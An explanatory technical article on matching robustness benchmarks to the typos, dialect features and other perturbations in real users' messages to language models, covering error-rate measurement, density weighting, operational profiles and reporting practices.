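Average accuracy can fall further in use than on the benchmark when an agent meets more disturbances than the test contained, when perturbations do more harm together than they do separately, or when a service receives a larger share of fragile inputs than the benchmark contains. It can also fall further when users perturb the inputs where this hurts accuracy but not those where it would help. In all these cases, the benchmark measures the relevant kind of loss, but under conditions that differ from those in use. Testing longer tasks, realistic combinations of perturbations or a different mix of questions could reveal the larger drop.

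In the other cases, $D$ can be accurate but measure the wrong quantity, so raising $p$ would not help. $D$ doesn't measure how many answers changed, how many seriously ill patients were told to stay at home, or how many extra tokens an agent used. An average over everyone doesn't show the loss for women or, if the changes were random, the loss from a chosen change. $D$ also doesn't cover anything the test left out, such as a dialect's vocabulary, a request phrased as a hint, or a shopfront in another country.

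## How can a test be matched to the perturbations users produce?

A team can estimate how much accuracy its model loses to its own users' perturbations. It measures how often and how heavily users perturb their messages, tests the model at several perturbation densities, and weights each result by the share of messages at that density. It then checks the estimate against real messages, because errors generated by a program may reduce accuracy more or less than errors people make.

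### Measuring real inputs

The team needs to take a random sample of messages, then measure what share contain a perturbation and how dense the perturbations are in each of those. An automatic checker can process thousands of messages, but it makes mistakes, so people should label some of the same messages by hand.

LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, compares text with hand-written patterns of common errors. *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language* (2018) says that most of what it flags are real errors, but that it misses many others. In *A context sensitive real-time Spell Checker with language adaptability* (2019), LanguageTool found nothing wrong in 42 per cent of German test sentences, though the designers of a competing program ran that comparison. Checkers can also flag correct words, as the one used in *PromptSet* often did.

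Hand labels make it possible to correct for both problems:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags. If the checker flags 4 errors per 100 words, with 75 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall, the true rate is 4 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 5 errors per 100 words. To estimate recall, labellers have to read unflagged text as well as flagged text, and they will not always agree. Two of the *PromptSet* researchers labelled the same words separately, which is presumably why they give the share of real mistakes as a range.

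Matching users' average error rate is not enough to make a test realistic, because the errors may be spread differently across conversations. Liu and colleagues ran LanguageTool on conversations with real and simulated users. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model told to act as a human user, had an error score of 9.91, close to the real users' 9.17. But the errors were distributed quite differently, and a typical conversation's error count would have to change by 4.02 to turn one distribution into the other. GPT-5.2 also wrote more than four times as many words. If the scores are errors per conversation, it made only about 1.5 errors per 100 words, compared with six for real users.

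Liu and colleagues labelled 90 conversations by hand to check a language model's classifications of, among other things, what each user wanted. The model identified users' intentions with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.77, so it assigned about 14 per cent more intention labels than they did. The hand labels did not cover spelling or grammar, so they don't show how accurate LanguageTool was on these messages.

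Comparing the results of two checkers can help estimate how much each one misses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two detectors of toxic language on users' messages in *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. One flagged 8.12 per cent of messages, the other flagged 6.05 per cent, and both flagged the same 3.73 per cent. If the detectors were independent and raised no false alarms, the true share of toxic messages would be $8.12 \times 6.05 / 3.73$, or about 13 per cent. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The two detectors are likely to catch the same obvious cases, which makes the estimate too low, while false alarms can make it too high.

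### Testing at several densities

The test should cover the densities found in real messages, plus 1.0 for comparison with other studies. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, for example, perturbs 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of words. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of French questions, targets 5 or 10 per cent of words for typos and missing accents, and 2.5 or 5 per cent for missing apostrophes, because fewer French words contain one. The heavier version of each question keeps every change in the lighter one and adds more, so any further drop in accuracy comes from the added changes and not from a new random draw.

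A program set to change a given share of a text often changes less. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) adjusted their program until the average share of changed tokens was within one percentage point of the target, and dropped any level it couldn't reach. They used four kinds of error common among learners of English (articles and similar words, prepositions, verbs, and spelling), mixed in the proportions found in collections of learners' writing.

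The researchers tested whether such errors make models rely more on stereotypes. WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, measures bias as the model's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its accuracy on sentences that contradict it. Averaged over five models, this gap widened by 0.3 points when 5 per cent of tokens contained an error, 1.8 points at 10 per cent, 3.3 at 20 per cent and 5.0 at 30 per cent.

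Marcuzzi and colleagues treat error rates of 10 to 20 per cent of tokens as typical of learners, a range that covers errors of every kind. The four kinds their program introduces account for only 37 to 43 per cent of the corrections in learners' writing, so at typical rates they would affect about 4 to 8 per cent of tokens. The results at 5 and 10 per cent are therefore the best guide to the harm these errors do, and the errors the program leaves out may do more.

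The team should also run the unperturbed questions twice to see how many answers change by chance. When Hu and colleagues did this, 7.5 per cent of answers changed.

### Weighting the results

Suppose that 60 per cent of messages are clean, 30 per cent are lightly perturbed, with about one word in 20 misspelled, and 10 per cent are heavily perturbed, with about one word in five misspelled. The team makes a light and a heavy version of every test question. The model scores 90 per cent on the clean version, 87 on the light one and 78 on the heavy one. Its expected accuracy in use is

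$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 87 + 0.1 \times 78 = 87.9 \text{ per cent}.$$

That is a drop of 2.1 points, compared with 12 points if every question is heavily perturbed. The result depends on the share of heavily perturbed messages, which the team knows only approximately. The second and third rows of this table increase that share and reduce the clean share by the same amount.

| Clean | Light | Heavy | Accuracy | Drop |
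|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 87.9% | 2.1 points |
| 65% | 30% | 5% | 88.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 86.7% | 3.3 points |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |

Each additional percentage point of heavily perturbed messages adds 0.12 points to the accuracy drop. If the team labels 100 messages and finds ten heavily perturbed, the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 6 to 17 per cent, so the drop could be between 1.6 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 messages and the same observed share, the interval narrows to between 8 and 12 per cent, and the drop to between 1.9 and 2.3 points. These intervals assume that the messages are independent, so the sample should not be dominated by a few users who write a lot.

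Errors in the test itself matter less because the weights shrink them. If the light and heavy drops each have a standard error of 1.1 points, these errors add at most about 0.4 points to the standard error of the final estimate.

Like the mixture formula, this calculation assumes that the messages users perturb are no more fragile than the rest. If the team suspects otherwise, it can calculate the shares and drops separately for each type of question. It can also test the assumption directly.

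### Checking against real messages

The most direct check starts with real messages that contain errors. People correct the errors without changing the content, and the model answers both versions. Graders mark the answers without knowing which version each one came from. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much real errors hurt the model's answers to messages that contain them.

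In the worked example, the synthetic test predicts an average loss of 5.25 points on perturbed messages (the 2.1-point overall drop divided by the 40 per cent of messages that are perturbed). If the loss on real perturbed messages is 10 points, either the errors the program inserts are too mild or users make errors in unusually fragile questions. The expected accuracy drop in real use would then be 4 points instead of 2.1.

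This check needs a fairly large sample. Suppose errors turn 8 per cent of 400 answers from right to wrong and 3 per cent from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 8. That is precise enough to reveal a badly mismatched test but not a slightly mismatched one. The check can also understate the harm, because the people correcting the messages have to leave out any they can't understand.

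Starting with users' own text avoids a weakness of Multi-VALUE's gold sets. Speakers made those sets by correcting sentences a program had written, so they added little that the program had left out.

An easier check is to compare the kinds of error in the program's output with those in users' messages. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) ran LanguageTool on sentences before and after a program had swapped words to mislead a model. Six categories of error were at least ten times as common after the swaps. If some kinds of error are similarly more common in a typo program's output than in users' messages, the program is making mistakes that people rarely make.

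### Probabilistic robustness

The 87.9 per cent in the worked example is an average of *probabilistic robustness*, the chance of a correct answer under random perturbation. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x + \delta) = y\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $\delta$ is a random perturbation and $P(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each perturbation to that input. In the example, this distribution leaves a question alone 60 per cent of the time, perturbs it lightly 30 per cent of the time and perturbs it heavily 10 per cent of the time.

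PRBench, the image benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures this for 229 models trained in 13 ways. Its scores include only images that the model classified correctly without noise. Multiplying a score by the model's ordinary accuracy therefore gives the share of all images that the model classifies correctly both with and without noise. The table shows this share for three versions of one classifier, tested on small photographs. The radius sets the strength of the noise, which the program can draw from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution.

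| Training method | No noise | Uniform, radius 0.03 | Uniform, radius 0.1 | Gaussian, radius 0.1 | Laplace, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 58.5% | 41.9% | 41.0% |
| With random uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Adversarial training trains a classifier on the most damaging perturbations a search can find. Zhang and colleagues report that it usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and they suggest there may be limited practical need for those methods. But the adversarially trained classifier is the worst of the three on clean images and under weak noise. On a mix of clean images and images with uniform noise of radius 0.1, it would beat the standard classifier only if more than about a third of the images were noisy.

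The score also depends heavily on the shape of the noise. At radius 0.1, the standard classifier gets 58.5 per cent of images right under uniform noise but about 41 per cent under Laplace noise. The formula can't determine which figure applies to a particular camera, so a team still has to measure the noise in real photographs, just as it has to count typos in real messages.

### Operational profiles

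For decades, software engineers have used a version of this idea called an *operational profile*, which describes the ways people will use a program and how often they will use each one. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) traces the term to work by Musa in 1993 and combines such profiles with measurements of robustness. For a chatbot, the profile might list short factual questions, long medical questions and requests for code, along with each group's share of messages and how often those messages contain typos.

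*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes testing with an operational profile as established practice for conventional software, supported by industry standards. It distinguishes this from testing meant to find as many failures as possible, which is closer to what a stress test at $p = 1.0$ does. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who ignore the operational profile may put their effort into finding failures that users almost never meet.

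### Current tools and designs

None of the following tools supplies an operational profile, but each helps with part of the job.

The *perturber* library by Tran has a fixed catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families. Two studies that use its "typos" rule with the same settings make identical changes, so their results are easier to compare. The catalogue marks a perturbation as in scope if a real user could produce it and it preserves the meaning. These criteria exclude eight entries, including hidden instructions, but allow replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which few people do by accident. Tran deliberately leaves the choice of perturbations to each benchmark's designer, who must also decide how to weight them.

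A *severity ladder* tests each kind of perturbation at increasing strengths. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) built a five-level ladder from 100 school maths problems. For most kinds of perturbation, Golsefid set the level by measuring how much the text changed, so a change intended as level 3 but measured as level 2 was recorded as level 2. A team could place users' messages on the same ladder by comparing each one with a corrected version.

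Golsefid's summary scores are less useful for estimating how much accuracy a model loses in use. The *collapse point* is the first level of perturbation at which accuracy falls below 80 per cent of the model's original score. The model in the worked example originally scored 90 per cent, so it would collapse below 72 per cent, and it still scores 78 per cent under heavy typos. A second score, *stability*, gives more weight to items that changed more. If a model answers a question correctly after a 10 per cent change to the text and incorrectly after a 40 per cent change, its stability is 20 per cent. But if nine in ten perturbed messages had the smaller change, its accuracy on them would be 90 per cent.

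Researchers have begun to design dialect generators to produce natural text rather than as many dialect features as possible. For *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native speakers, many of them linguists, rated how common each dialect feature is. Their ratings matched those in the atlas of English dialects for only 34 per cent of grammatical features. The ratings determine whether a rule is used in a conversation at all, with the same probabilities as in *Multi-VALUE*. A language model then applies the chosen grammar rules and is instructed to "Apply rules for naturalness, not for every applicable candidate."

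Native speakers preferred the result to text from *Trans-EnV* in about 99 per cent of comparisons. But both versions were synthetic, so this doesn't show that features appear as often as they do in speakers' own messages. The instruction also doesn't always work. In one Australian example, the model changed "you" to "youse" in all three places where it could.

### Privacy, change and rare cases

Collecting real messages puts users' privacy at risk. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced IP addresses with codes. They acknowledge that researchers might still link one person's conversations through those codes and browser details. The software may also miss misspelled names, so messages with many typos could be especially hard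 to anonymise. A company can reduce the risk by counting errors as messages arrive and storing only the counts, but it still needs some real text from consenting users for the final check.

Measured shares also go out of date. WildChat covers April 2023 to May 2024, and most use moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in that time. People may type less carefully as they learn that a model understands them anyway, or stop typing. Hu and colleagues simulated a dictation tool that compresses spoken requests before sending them. The tool lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, by 26.3 points, partly because compression can change the question. Typos from neighbouring keys lowered it by only 4.2 points. If many users switched to such a dictation tool, an estimate of the accuracy drop based on typing errors could be far too low.

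Rare but serious failures can have little effect on a weighted average. Suppose one message in 1,000 describes a possible overdose, and typos lower accuracy on those messages from 90 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. A medical service should perturb every such message in a separate test and set a minimum accuracy for them, however rare they are.

### What to report

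A reader can apply a benchmark's results to a different group of users if the report includes:

- the level at which $p$ applies, such as per message, per word or per eligible site
- the realised change, as the share of messages altered and the average share of words or characters changed in each
- accuracy at every density tested, including zero and 1.0
- the incidence assumed, with its source, date and margin of error
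- the average drop and the worst drop, with the number of perturbations and random draws behind each
- the loss for affected users, which in the worked example is 12 points for someone whose every message is heavily perturbed, compared with 2.1 points on average
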